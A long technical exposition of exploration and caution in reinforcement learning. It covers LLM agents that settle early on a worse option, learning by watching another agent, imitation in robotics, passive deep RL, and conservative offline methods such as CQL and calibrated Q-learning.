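Ana has a negative opinion 50% of the time if Ben liked the restaurant and 62.5% of the time if he didn't. Even if Ben doesn't tell her what he thought of his meal, or she doesn't care, his dislike affects her opinion because it removes a chance for her to change her mind. But if Ben alone decided whether they went back, Ana's opinion would be unbiased on average, because how many meals she had would no longer depend on her first impression.

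### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models often base their choices on past results listed in their prompt, so they could show the hot stove effect too. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent delegated arithmetic questions to one of two peers for 50 rounds. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agent saw only the results of the peer it picked, and its prompt included a reminder that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. In 30 runs each, GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds and stay with it, even though it was often the worse one.

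With success rates of 60% and 40%, the Qwen model still favoured the worse peer in the last ten rounds of half its runs. Choi and colleagues then gave it a standard exploration formula, which scores each peer by

$$\text{success rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}$$

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has picked that peer. The score of a neglected peer keeps rising. A peer that failed its only attempt would get another within about ten rounds, even if the other peer had never made a mistake. With the formula in its prompt, the model ended up favouring the worse peer in 23.3% of runs. When a calculator worked out the scores, this never happened.

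An early failure by the better peer would explain these runs if the agent then stopped choosing that peer and so saw no further results to correct its impression. But the counts of how often the agents chose each peer can't rule out that some stuck with their first pick regardless of how it performed. The agents also settled on one peer when both were equally good.

Training can make agents more likely to abandon the best option early. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) followed agents through 300 rounds and counted how often they permanently stopped choosing the best option. It found that agents trained on such tasks did this more often than the original model, even though they lost less reward overall. Within a single run, the trained agents chose the best option either almost always or very rarely. Giving up on an option early avoids losing reward to further exploration, and it increases reward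 on average if the early results usually point to the right option.

Other failures look similar but have different causes. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a budget of 60 noisy measurements to find the best candidate in a simulated laboratory. In a generated search problem, three of the models spent 75% to 94% of the measurements they used re-testing candidates. They re-tested less when given a list of untried candidates, so they had been short of ideas rather than put off by bad results. Some small models repeat a failed action instead of avoiding it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that they wrote exactly the same failed command again in 19% of cases after seeing it fail, compared with 0% before, mostly because they copied it from the transcript.

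The two older models that Horowitz and Plonsky tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, avoided the risky option for one round after a large loss and then mostly returned to it. They too could see the forgone payoffs. A direct test of the hot stove effect would show these payoffs to some agents and hide them from others, which none of these experiments did.

Agents that write notes for their own later use can also let one unlucky result affect later choices. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 models on 256 invented tasks, each with two tools. The better tool had worked in 80–93% of past runs and the worse one in 50–70%, but in the previous run the better tool had failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson along with the full record and chose a tool. It picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared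 with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note. A lucky success with the worse tool had no comparable effect.

Missing data can't explain this, because the record covered at least 180 runs of each tool. One more failure in 300 runs lowers a 90% success rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Some of the models may have treated the failure as a sign that the tool was still broken. The lesson had an effect of about 18 percentage points when the record didn't rule out that possibility, and about 4 when it described failures as independent one-off events. Six models accounted for most of the effect, and the other five changed little.

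Nakayashiki looked at one choice after one failure, so the experiment doesn't show how long the avoidance would last. When the record showed that the better tool had just succeeded, an agent with the same lesson chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. A new success with the better tool would therefore probably undo the damage, but an agent that has switched tools won't see one. Instructing the model, when it wrote the lesson, to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known at the time reduced the share of bad choices to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and letting the model say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%.

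## Learning by watching another agent

A learner that has stopped taking an action can still get new evidence about it by watching another agent take it. If no further choices follow the action, seeing the other agent's payoffs is enough, as when a friend tries the same option. If more choices follow, the payoff also depends on what the other agent does next, and the learner's update rule determines whether those later choices affect its estimate of the action's value.

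### Watching someone cross the ledge

In the two-path example, the SARSA learner whose exploration ended abruptly values Ledge at −6.95 and Detour at −4, so it always takes Detour. Suppose it now watches a steady walker who takes Ledge and then Forward on every attempt. The learner sees each state, action and reward, and applies the SARSA rule to them as if they were its own.

Each crossing gives a target of −1 + (−1) = −2. With a step size of 0.5, the first crossing raises the estimate for Ledge from −6.95 to about −4.48, and the second to about −3.24. The learner now prefers Ledge, although it hasn't taken it since exploration ended.

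If the walker is less steady and steps off the ledge 5% of the time, the target averages −6.95, which is where the estimate started. This walker makes the same mistakes the learner made while exploring, so watching it doesn't change the estimate on average. If the walker steps off 20% of the time, the average target is −1 + 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−100) = −21.8, and the learner ends up more cautious than before.

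The table shows where the estimate for Ledge settles, on average, for three learners. Each starts with an estimate of −6.95 for Ledge and already has the right values for Forward and Step-off.

| The walker | SARSA | Q-learning | β-pessimistic, w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always crosses safely | −2 | −2 | −6.95 |
| Steps off 5% of the time | −6.95 | −2 | −6.95 |
| Steps off 20% of the time | −21.8 | −2 | −6.95 |
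| Always takes Detour | −6.95 | −6.95 | −6.95 |

The SARSA learner estimates the value of the walker's policy, so its estimates reflect the walker's clumsiness and can also reflect the walker's caution. If Retreat, worth −8, is also available on the ledge and a nervous walker always chooses it, the learner will value Ledge at −9, even though the walker never falls.

Q-learning needs only the outcome of each action. Watching two attempts that both end in a fall would still raise its estimate for Ledge from −6.95 to −3.24, because the falls count against Step-off and the best action on the ledge is still worth −1. How well the walker does doesn't affect the β-pessimistic learner, because its target always gives 5% of the weight to stepping off. None of the three learns anything about Ledge by watching a walker take Detour.

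These results assume a small step size. With a step size of 0.5, a single observed fall can lower the SARSA estimate for Ledge from −2 to −51.5, and five safe crossings then raise it above −4. A learner watching the walker who falls 5% of the time would therefore prefer Ledge about 77% of the time, even though its estimate for Ledge averages −6.95.

As with a learner's own faults, it matters which action each fall is recorded under. If the walker stumbles on 20% of its attempts to go Forward and Q-learning records these falls under Forward, it too will value Ledge at −21.8. That value is correct if the ledge is slippery, but wrong if the walker is clumsy and the learner isn't. The learner can't tell which is true by watching one walker, but seeing a second one cross the same ledge safely would suggest that the first was clumsy.

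### Copying a cautious demonstrator

An agent can also learn by copying another agent's actions without estimating what they are worth. This is called imitation learning, and its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to reproduce the action that a demonstrator took in each state. Behaviour cloning needs no rewards, so it copies a demonstrator's avoidance of the ledge whether or not there was a good reason for it.

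Copying can remove another agent's occasional mistakes while preserving its consistent caution. If a walker steps off 20% of the time and the learner copies only the walker's most common action, the learner will go Forward every time. But if the walker always takes Detour, the learner will too.

In robotics, demonstrators often pass on their caution as slowness. A person usually demonstrates a task by operating the robot remotely, and Oh, Domae and Yagi (2026) explain in *EgoSpeedUp* that operators put precision and success ahead of speed. Even experienced operators can move less smoothly when controlling a robot remotely than when working by hand. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* that novices often hesitate or pause where experienced operators don't. A robot that copies these demonstrations reproduces their slow pace along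 with the task.

Choosing only the fastest demonstrations does little to fix this. Moon and colleagues trained a policy on the fastest recordings in a large collection, which were 1.5 times as fast as the collection as a whole. In simulation, the resulting robot was only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on everything. In a cup-stacking task on a real robot, a policy trained on the shortest quarter of the demonstrations succeeded in only 9 of 30 trials, though having far less data may account for some of the failures.

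Moon and colleagues instead kept every demonstration and changed its timing. They trained a model to predict how fast people move along a path from its shape, the camera images along it and the task instruction. The training data included slow remote-controlled demonstrations and faster ones in which people moved a gripper by hand, so the model could estimate how fast people moving the gripper by hand would have followed a path recorded by remote control. The new timing also removed pauses, because it depended on how far the gripper had moved, not on how long the recording lasted. A robot trained on the retimed demonstrations stacked the cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02 and succeeded just as often, in 29 of 30 trials.

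A robot can also learn how fast to do a task from videos of people doing it by hand. Oh and colleagues split each robot demonstration and each human video into the same phases, such as approach, grasp, place and release. For each phase, they divide the number of recorded steps in the robot demonstration by the number in each video and average the results. If a robot takes 30 steps to grasp an object and two people take 10 and 15, the ratios are 3 and 2, so the robot learns to grasp 2.5 times as fast. If the average is below 1, they leave the robot's speed unchanged, so a slow human can't make the robot slower. The human videos have about twice as many steps per second as the robot demonstrations, so the method aims for only about half of human speed.

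They tested this on straightening a rope and moving a small tower of blocks, using 80 robot demonstrations and 40 human videos for each task. Success rates rose by 25 percentage points on average, and successful attempts took 36.5% less time. The operators' slow pace therefore wasn't improving reliability. A quick swing helps to straighten a rope, so moving slowly can make that task harder.

A human's pace is useful evidence only if the robot can match it. Moon and colleagues point out that this pace may exceed the limits of the robot's motors, and they use a controller that slows the robot only where it would reach a limit. In a towel-folding task, with the recorded timing unchanged, this controller succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 13% for a standard controller. *SAIL* (2025) reports speeds up to four times those of the demonstrations, but notes that faster movement changes how the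 robot responds to commands, which can put it in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

Another approach is to speed up demonstrations more in the parts of a task that need less care. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) trains a preliminary policy on the demonstrations and measures how much its actions vary at each point. It speeds up the demonstration more where the actions vary widely, on the assumption that precision matters less there. This does not require a faster demonstrator, but the assumption could fail if operators' actions vary because a point is difficult.

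All of these methods preserve the demonstrator's route. A robot that learned Detour from its operator would learn to take Detour faster. If there is a reward, the robot can also test whether the operator's pace was necessary. *SpeedAug* (2025) first trains a policy on demonstrations played at different speeds and then improves it with reinforcement learning. *SpeedTuning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to speed up an existing policy, without new demonstrations. Both require the robot to try the faster movements itself, in addition to any learning by watching.

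### A robot that learned from another program

A learner that estimates values can do better than the agent it watches. In *Reinforcement Learning for Visual Servoing of a Mobile Robot*, Gaskett, Fletcher and Zelinsky (2000) used Q-learning to teach a wheeled robot to approach an object until it appeared at a chosen point in the camera image. The robot lost reward when the object appeared far from this point, and also for using energy and moving jerkily.

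The robot's first 200 experiences came from a different program, which made it wander towards open floor. The designers could calculate the reward for each recorded step because it depended only on the camera image and the robot's movement, so it didn't matter that the wandering program had a different purpose. The robot performed adequately after 15 minutes with this data, but needed a long time to start moving purposefully without it.

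The wandering program never drove backwards, but the robot learned to reverse when it was too close to an object. It couldn't have learned this by copying the program, or from the recorded steps, which contained no examples of reversing. The program gave it a useful start, but it probably learned to reverse from its own later attempts.

In a second experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for a Vision Based Mobile Robot*, Gaskett, Fletcher and Zelinsky (2000) had the robot's two behaviours learn from each other. They replaced the wandering program with one that also learned by Q-learning, and gave each learner the data collected while the other controlled the robot. They call the ability to learn from such data "policy-insensitivity". They argue that a learner that needs a teacher to show it good behaviour is limited by the teacher's ability, while one that receives rewards can also learn from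 bad experiences.

In his 2002 thesis on robot control, Gaskett recommends passive observation as a way to shorten experiments. His robot observed its own body while another program controlled it. Unlike most observers, it did not have to translate someone else's movements into its own, because the motors and sensors were the same.

Even then, the data had to include the right information. Early versions left out the robot's speed, and learning failed. The robot could accelerate only gradually, so one command made little difference to the next camera image, and sensor noise hid that difference.

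The range of experience also matters, whether it comes from watching or acting. Gaskett, Brown and colleagues (2003), in *Learning Implicit Models during Target Pursuit*, trained two controllers to point a camera, one at still objects and the other at a swinging weight. The second followed the weight without delay, but when the weight was held still to one side, the camera barely moved for 17 seconds because the controller had learned to move as if the weight were swinging. When a still object appeared to the camera's left, the controller turned the camera to the right.

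### Seeing the results but not the actions

An observer often can't see which action another agent chose. It may see a walker move from the start to the ledge without knowing which command produced the movement. In *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Price and Boutilier (1999) showed that a learner can still use what it sees. They call the observed agent a mentor, even if it isn't trying to teach.

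The observer keeps a count of where the mentor goes from each state. It treats these counts as describing one extra action, whose name it doesn't know, and estimates the value of a state as

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\;\; \sum_{s'} P_m(s'\mid s)\,V(s')\Big\}$$

Here R(s) is the observer's own reward in state s, P is its estimate of where its own actions lead, and Pₘ is its estimate of where the mentor goes. The first sum gives the value of an action the observer knows about, and the second gives the value of doing whatever the mentor does.

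The maximum protects the observer from a clumsy mentor. If the observer knows how to go Forward safely, it can ignore a mentor who falls 20% of the time. But if it has no useful experience of its own on the ledge, it may have only the mentor's falls to learn from.

The method makes several demands on what the observer sees and knows:

- **States.** The observer sees exactly where the mentor is before and after each step.
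- **Rewards.** It knows its own reward for each situation. It doesn't need to know the mentor's rewards or share its goals.
- **Abilities.** It can do everything the mentor can, with the same results.
- **Independence.** The mentor's actions don't affect what happens to the observer.

The requirement about abilities matters for the ledge because an observer with a fault that makes it fall would wrongly learn from a steady walker's safe crossings that it could cross safely too.

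Price and Boutilier tested their method in a maze much like the two-path example. The observer could reach its goal by a long, safe route or by a shortcut between squares that sent any agent touching them back to the start. A learner that often moved at random rarely got through the shortcut, so it usually found the long route first. The mentor regularly used the shortcut on its way between two other places.

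Watching the mentor didn't help the observer find the long route any sooner. But once the observer had found that route and knew what the far end of the shortcut was worth, it recognised the shortcut at once and reached the goal almost twice as often. A learner without a mentor kept to the long route for much longer. Watching the mentor had given the observer the evidence it needed about the shortcut, even though the mentor never went to the observer's goal.

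In a larger maze, where the only solution was 133 steps long, a learner without a mentor needed about 150,000 steps to find a reasonably reliable way to the goal, while the observer needed about 20,000. Price and Boutilier also found that mentors who acted somewhat randomly gave broader guidance because they visited more of the maze. An observer may therefore learn less about the alternatives from a very skilled mentor.

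Sparse observations can also make a learner too optimistic. In another test, Price and Boutilier placed four valuable squares behind obstacles. The observer couldn't move diagonally, but its initial beliefs allowed a small chance that it could slip in through a corner. The mentor walked round the outside, so observing it gave no evidence against this belief, and the observer kept getting stuck trying to reach the squares. Price and Boutilier fixed this by making the observer compare cautious lower estimates of the two values in the formula. If the estimate based on the mentor was too uncertain, the observer relied on its own experience and eventually escaped.

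### The tandem experiments

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that watching often fails even when the observer sees everything that a successful learner saw, which seems to be when it is most likely to work. They took the idea for their study from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only that animal developed adequate vision.

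Ostrovski and colleagues paired two neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights. The active network played a video game and learned from its experience. The passive network learned from the same data in the same order, but played only when the researchers tested it. Both trained for 200 million steps, using a version of the deep Q-network that reduces overestimation.

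Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally did much worse than the active one. After 100 million steps, the two networks ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of the states the active network visited, on average. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the active network's highest-ranked action and to differ for the others. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values.

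A small version of this problem can arise on the ledge. A learner that starts with all its estimates at 0 and watches only the steady walker never sees anyone step off. Like the learner whose supervisor had prevented every fall, it steps off when it first reaches the ledge by itself. An active learner would have made and corrected this mistake during training, but a passive learner doesn't discover it until someone puts it in control.

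In a neural network, updating one estimate also changes others, so estimates for rarely seen actions can drift. Ostrovski and colleagues investigated three possible causes of the passive network's failure: bootstrapping from its own poor estimates, too few examples of the less common actions, and the way it generalises from one estimate to another.

#### Testing the suspected causes

One experiment tested the role of bootstrapping by giving the passive network the same targets as the active one. Overestimation disappeared, but the passive network still learned effectively only in the easiest games, such as Pong. Bootstrapping therefore made the errors larger but was not their main cause.

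The passive network came closer to the active network's performance when the active network explored more during training and so took more varied actions. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action, made no substantial difference. This randomness disturbs play but doesn't provide more examples of the actions that the active network rarely chooses.

Ostrovski and colleagues also ran a stricter test in which both networks started with the same weights. They trained one network for part of the usual time and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, while the copy continued to learn from the original's games. The copy started as a good player and received data from its own initial policy, yet its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

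Switching from Q-learning to SARSA didn't prevent the passive learner's performance from collapsing. It learned accurate values for the actions that the agent it watched usually took, but made large errors on the unusual ones. When it then chose the action it rated best, it sometimes picked one it had overrated by mistake. Training directly on the total rewards, without bootstrapping, failed in a similar way. So on-policy learning does not protect a passive learner that later acts on its values, because choosing the best-rated action is a different policy from the one that it watched.

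The gap between the two learners also depended on the network's design. In small control tasks, it was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones. In the Atari games, the passive network did better when it shared more of its layers with the active one. When it shared all but the last layer, it played as well as the active network. Extra training on the same data made the passive network perform worse, so it wasn't simply learning too slowly.

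In these experiments, the most damaging errors were overestimates, which made the learner reckless rather than cautious. But a passive learner can't correct its underestimates either, because it can't explore. Penalizing untried actions can reduce the overestimates, but it also makes the learner more conservative.

#### Adding some experience of its own

When 10–20% of the passive network's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. Its own play helps because the passive network then tries the actions it currently overrates, which may differ from the ones the active network tried.

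Chen, Shi and colleagues (*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, 2025) found a similar pattern in learners that build a model of how the world works and train their policies inside that model. They compared active and passive learners on 31 tasks, including simulated walking, handling objects and simple games. Passive learners often improved faster at first, because they could see the active learner's successful attempts from the start, but they generally ended up performing worse.

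A passive learner's policy can exploit mistakes in its model. If the model wrongly predicts a large reward somewhere, the policy learns to go there, and no new data arrives to correct the prediction. In a simple maze, the active learner reached the goal and the passive ones didn't. A passive learner that drew on the full record at random went to places that the active learner had seldom visited. The places on its final route had a median of 54.5 visits in the training data, compared with 650 for those on the active learner's route.

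Chen and colleagues also trained passive learners on only the second half of the active learner's record, which they treated as expert data because the active learner had learned the task by then. These passive learners did even worse than those trained on the whole record, because competent attempts covered fewer situations and left out the early failures, which were useful for learning what to do after a mistake.

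Data collected purely by exploring covered much more, and some passive learners trained on it matched an active learner that had practised the task. For difficult tasks, such as running on four legs, too much of the exploration was irrelevant, and rewarding the data collector for both exploring and doing the task worked better.

Chen and colleagues also let passive learners collect some of their own data. When this data made up 10% of the total, it restored performance to about the active learner's level, although the amount needed varied between tasks. They then had the learner collect data only when its model made unusually large errors during test runs. This achieved similar performance with self-collected data averaging 5.67% of the total, ranging from 0.5% in a simple version of Space Invaders to 9.8% in a task of picking up and placing an object. The learner still had to act in the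 real environment to measure those errors, so a learner with only a fixed record couldn't use this method.

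## Learning from fixed records with a penalty on untried actions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as hospital records or logs from a robot's human operators. It suits tasks where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive. Like the passive networks that watched another network play, an offline learner can't test the actions it overrates. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value also tends to select the worst overestimates. Many offline methods therefore lower the estimates of actions that are rare in the record. This makes the learner safer to deploy, but it may avoid a good action just because few people took it.

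### How a few lucky results mislead the learner

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give an example with 1,000 actions that each return a reward of 1 or 0. The first action returns 1 in 99% of tries, and each of the others does so in 1% of tries. The record contains 10,000 tries of the first action and one try of each of the others. About ten of those 999 actions will have returned 1 on their only try, so their recorded average is 1, compared with about 0.99 for the first action. A learner that picks the action with the highest average will therefore almost always choose one that returns 1 in only 1% of tries.

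The learner would do better to compare the lowest value that the data make plausible for each action. A standard formula subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the average of n tries, where δ is the accepted chance that the result is still too high. With δ = 0.001, the first action scores 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 and each lucky action scores 1 − 1.86 = −0.86, so the learner now correctly picks the first action.

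Few real problems have 1,000 actions, but many have an enormous number of policies. Twenty yes-or-no decisions already allow more than a million, most of them bad and nearly all of them missing from the record. Let V(π) be the true value of policy π, V̂(π) its estimated value, and V* the value of the best policy. Buckman and colleagues prove that a learner that picks the policy with the highest estimate loses at most

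$$\min_\pi\big[(V^*-V(\pi))+(V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi))\big]+\max_\pi\big[\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)\big]$$

compared with the best policy. The first part is small if there is at least one good policy that the learner doesn't badly underrate. The second part is small only if the learner doesn't badly overrate any policy at all, which is much harder to achieve. If every estimate is at or below the true value, the second part is at most zero and only the first part matters.

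The penalty may make the learner reject the best policy because the record contains little data about it. How long this lasts depends on the kind of penalty. A penalty based on uncertainty, like the one in the formula above, shrinks as the record grows. A penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour remains even with unlimited data, so the learner may never find the best policy. Buckman and colleagues knew of no reliable way to calculate the uncertainty penalty for neural networks, and most methods they reviewed resembled the other kind. In their tests on Freeway, a simple video game, the penalised learner did little better than copying the recorded behaviour, while a learner with no penalty was nearly optimal on records that contained a moderate amount of random play.

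### Conservative Q-learning

The best-known method of this kind is conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In its most common form, the learner adjusts its estimates to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

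where both averages run over the record. Here α is the strength of the penalty, not the step size, and μ(a|s) is the share of recorded choices in state s that were action a.

1. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, and it is always slightly above the highest estimate in the state. Making it smaller lowers all the estimates, but mostly the highest ones.
2. The sum after the minus sign is the average estimate for the actions in the record. Because of the minus sign, minimising the whole expression raises these estimates, and it raises common actions more than rare ones.
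3. The squared term is the ordinary temporal-difference error, which pulls the estimate for each recorded action towards its usual target, y.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty makes a policy's average estimate in every recorded state a lower bound on its true value. For a fixed policy, the proof assumes that the penalty lowers the estimates for the actions the policy would take and that the record includes all of those actions. If the record also showed exactly how the world responds, any α above 0 would be enough. With a limited record, α has to be large enough to outweigh the sampling error, and the necessary α shrinks as the record grows. If the policy changes during training, the proof also requires it to change slowly.

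CQL guarantees a lower bound only on the policy's average value, not on each action's value, so it can still overrate actions that are common in the record. Dropping the second term would make every estimate a lower bound, but it would also make the learner more pessimistic than necessary.

The penalty greatly improved performance. Trained on records from moderately skilled controllers of three simulated walking and hopping bodies, the soft actor-critic algorithm scored −4.3, 0.8 and 0.9, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. CQL, which adds its penalty to the same algorithm, scored 44.4, 58.0 and 79.2. CQL also guided a four-legged robot through medium-sized mazes in more than half of its attempts by joining parts of different recorded routes. The best earlier method in the comparison succeeded in 8%.

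### The penalty in a single state

With only one decision to make, we can work out exactly how far CQL lowers each estimate. Let r(a) be the average reward for action a, and let σ(a) be the action's softmax share,

$$\sigma(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}$$

which is how often a learner would take the action if it chose in proportion to e^Q. The slope of the logarithm with respect to Q(a) is σ(a). At the minimum, the slope of the whole expression is zero, so

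$$\alpha\,\big(\sigma(a)-\mu(a)\big)+\mu(a)\,\big(Q(a)-r(a)\big)=0$$

and dividing by μ(a) gives

$$Q(a)=r(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\sigma(a)}{\mu(a)}-1\right)$$

CQL's value estimates are therefore too low for actions that the learner would take more often than they appear in the record, and too high for actions it would take less often.

In the two-path example, suppose an operator has recorded many attempts and always went Forward on the ledge. We treat the start as the only decision, with a reward of −2 for Ledge and −4 for Detour, and set α to 1. Both estimates affect σ, so we have to solve for them together.

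| Share of the record that takes Ledge | Estimate for Ledge | Estimate for Detour | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.48 | −3.52 | Ledge |
| 10% | −4.40 | −3.73 | Detour |
| 1% | −6.75 | −3.95 | Detour |
| 0% | Falls without limit | Approaches −4 | Detour |

In the second row, σ for Ledge is 0.34, so the penalty is 0.34/0.1 − 1 = 2.4. The learner rejects Ledge even though every crossing in the record was safe. A longer record wouldn't help, because the formula uses the share of attempts that took Ledge, not the number. The estimate is −4.40 whether the record has 100 crossings in 1,000 attempts or 100,000 in a million. The learner prefers Ledge only if its share is above 19% or, with a share of 10%, if α is below 0.45.

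If nobody in the record took Ledge, μ is 0 and the slope is just ασ(a), which is always positive. Every update therefore lowers the estimate, and no recorded reward raises it again. The decline slows as σ shrinks, and each tenfold increase in the number of updates lowers the estimate by about another 2.3. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate would be about −15.5 after a million updates. A neural network's estimates affect one another, so they may not fall in exactly this way, but the record still contains nothing to stop them from falling.

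If the record contains any crossings, the operator can remove this caution by setting α to 0 and training again on the same record. The estimate then returns to −2 without any new attempts. If the penalty stays on, crossings must make up a larger share of the record. Adding 113 crossings to a record with 100 in 1,000 attempts would be enough, whether the learner or someone else makes them. But if the learner adds to the record by taking Detour, it becomes more cautious. After 9,000 more detours, crossings make up only 1% of the record and the estimate has fallen to −6.75, although nothing bad has happened on the ledge.

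If the record has no crossings, setting α to 0 stops the decline but doesn't reverse it. To reverse it, either the learner or an agent whose attempts it can add to the record has to cross the ledge.

### When the learner starts to act

Engineers often use offline training only as a first stage, then let the learner act and continue learning, which is called online training. During this second stage, a CQL learner's low estimates can make it abandon good behaviour. Suppose its best action is worth 10 and another is worth 5, and it underrates both by 8, estimating them at 2 and −3. It ranks them correctly, but if it tries the second action, that action's estimate rises towards 5 and overtakes the 2. The learner then switches to the worse action until it has tried the better one again and corrected that estimate too.

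Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, found this pattern in a simulated task where a robot arm picks up an object. CQL's performance fell when online training began and recovered while its estimates rose to a realistic level. Their remedy, calibrated Q-learning, changes one line of the program. In the part of the penalty that lowers estimates, it replaces Q(s,a) with

$$\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V_\mu(s)\big)$$

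where V_μ(s) is the average total reward that the recorded behaviour went on to earn from state s. The penalty stops lowering an estimate once it is below this value. If the recorded behaviour earned 6 on average, the estimate for the best action would stay at about 6 or above, and an action worth 5 would no longer look better.

The floor also limits how far the penalty can lower the estimates for untried actions. If everyone in the two-path record took Detour, the estimate for Ledge would stop falling at −4 instead of reaching −15.5. With the penalty off and a step size of 0.1, one safe crossing would lift it above Detour's true value of −4. Starting from −15.5, this would take 19 safe crossings. In both cases, something still has to make the learner try Ledge the first time.

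Nakamoto and colleagues compared several methods on 11 simulated tasks, including mazes, kitchen chores and a robotic hand. Regret in the table is the average shortfall during online training, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Method | Score before online training | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| Calibrated Q-learning | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL, with the penalty removed for online training | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |

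The two methods performed about equally well at first, so calibration showed an advantage only once the learner could act. In a task where the robotic hand turns a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 while that of calibrated Q-learning rose from 79 to 99. Calibration mattered most for narrow records. CQL never recovered from its initial drop when the record came from a controller that always took the same route through a maze. The two methods did equally well when the record covered the maze widely, because CQL's estimates were already realistic.

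Later work found that the learner can do without the penalty after a short transition, although the last row seems to suggest that it must stay on. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied learners that discard the record when online training begins. CQL's success rate on a kitchen task fell almost to zero and didn't recover. The learner's first new steps led to situations where it had very low estimates for unfamiliar actions. Those estimates entered the targets for the actions it had just taken, which lowered its estimates for behaviour that had been working.

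Zhou and colleagues first let the trained policy act for 5,000 steps without learning, then trained it on this data using an ordinary algorithm without a pessimistic penalty. On a real robot arm that had to insert a block into a frame, this raised the success rate from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, 11 of which were spent collecting the first data. In their simulated tasks, keeping calibrated Q-learning's penalty after the same 5,000 steps made learning much slower, even though the penalty had helped produce a good starting policy from the record.

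Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that online training should preserve either the recorded behaviour or the policy learned from it, whichever performs better. This rule predicted the more successful approach in 45 of 63 settings and the wrong one in 3. In the other 15, the rule either favoured one approach when the two did about equally well, or predicted no difference when one did better.

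### Newer methods and harder tasks

*What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) reports that by 2024 the best methods had little room left to improve on D4RL, the set of tasks behind most of the scores above. Researchers have since moved to a harder set called OGBench, where calibrated Q-learning does badly. In *DeFlow*, Mu and Zhang (2026) report that calibrated Q-learning scored 0 both before and after online training on a task where a simulated humanoid has to walk through a maze. Their own method went from 13 to 65, and IFQL, another recent method, went from 56 to 82.

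Both of these newer methods get much of their caution from restricting the policy instead of lowering the value estimates. They train a model to imitate the range of actions in the record, then either choose the best-rated of several actions the model suggests or slightly correct one suggestion. This keeps the learner close to recorded behaviour without very low value estimates for all other actions.

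A policy that performs poorly after offline training can still perform well after online training. In a task with two cubes, *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method's success rate rose from 15% after offline training to 99% after a million online steps. This method plans several actions at a time, as does another that rose from 43% to 100%. A similar method that plans one action at a time rose from 28% to 77%.

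Imitation can also narrow a learner's behaviour after training on the fixed record ends. If the imitation model keeps training online, it gradually starts to imitate the learner's own recent actions. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) found that this quickly reduced the variety of actions and deprived the value estimates of useful exploration. Keeping the original imitation model fixed improved results substantially in seven groups of OGBench tasks.

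Overly cautious estimates remain a problem on some older tasks too. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that calibrated Q-learning ended with worse results than two less pessimistic methods on simulated walking tasks because it learned less from the record. The study attributes this to small records and to pessimism that kept the learner from using a few very successful attempts. Kim and Oh (2026) reduce excessive pessimism in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by using several recorded steps in each target, which brings the estimates closer to the rewards the recorded behaviour actually received.

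### Cautious estimates and optimistic exploration

Learners that act from the beginning also often use pessimistic estimates. Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, using value estimates from a separate network, the critic. Many train several critics and use the lowest estimate. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a standard way to prevent overestimation.

Using the lowest estimate discourages exploration, because critics disagree most about unfamiliar actions. If two critics make independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the lower of their estimates is 0.56s too low on average. This is 0.28 for a familiar action with s = 0.5 and 2.8 for an unfamiliar one with s = 5, so the unfamiliar action would have to be about 2.5 better before the actor preferred it. Trying the action would reduce the disagreement, but the low estimate makes the actor less likely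 to try it.

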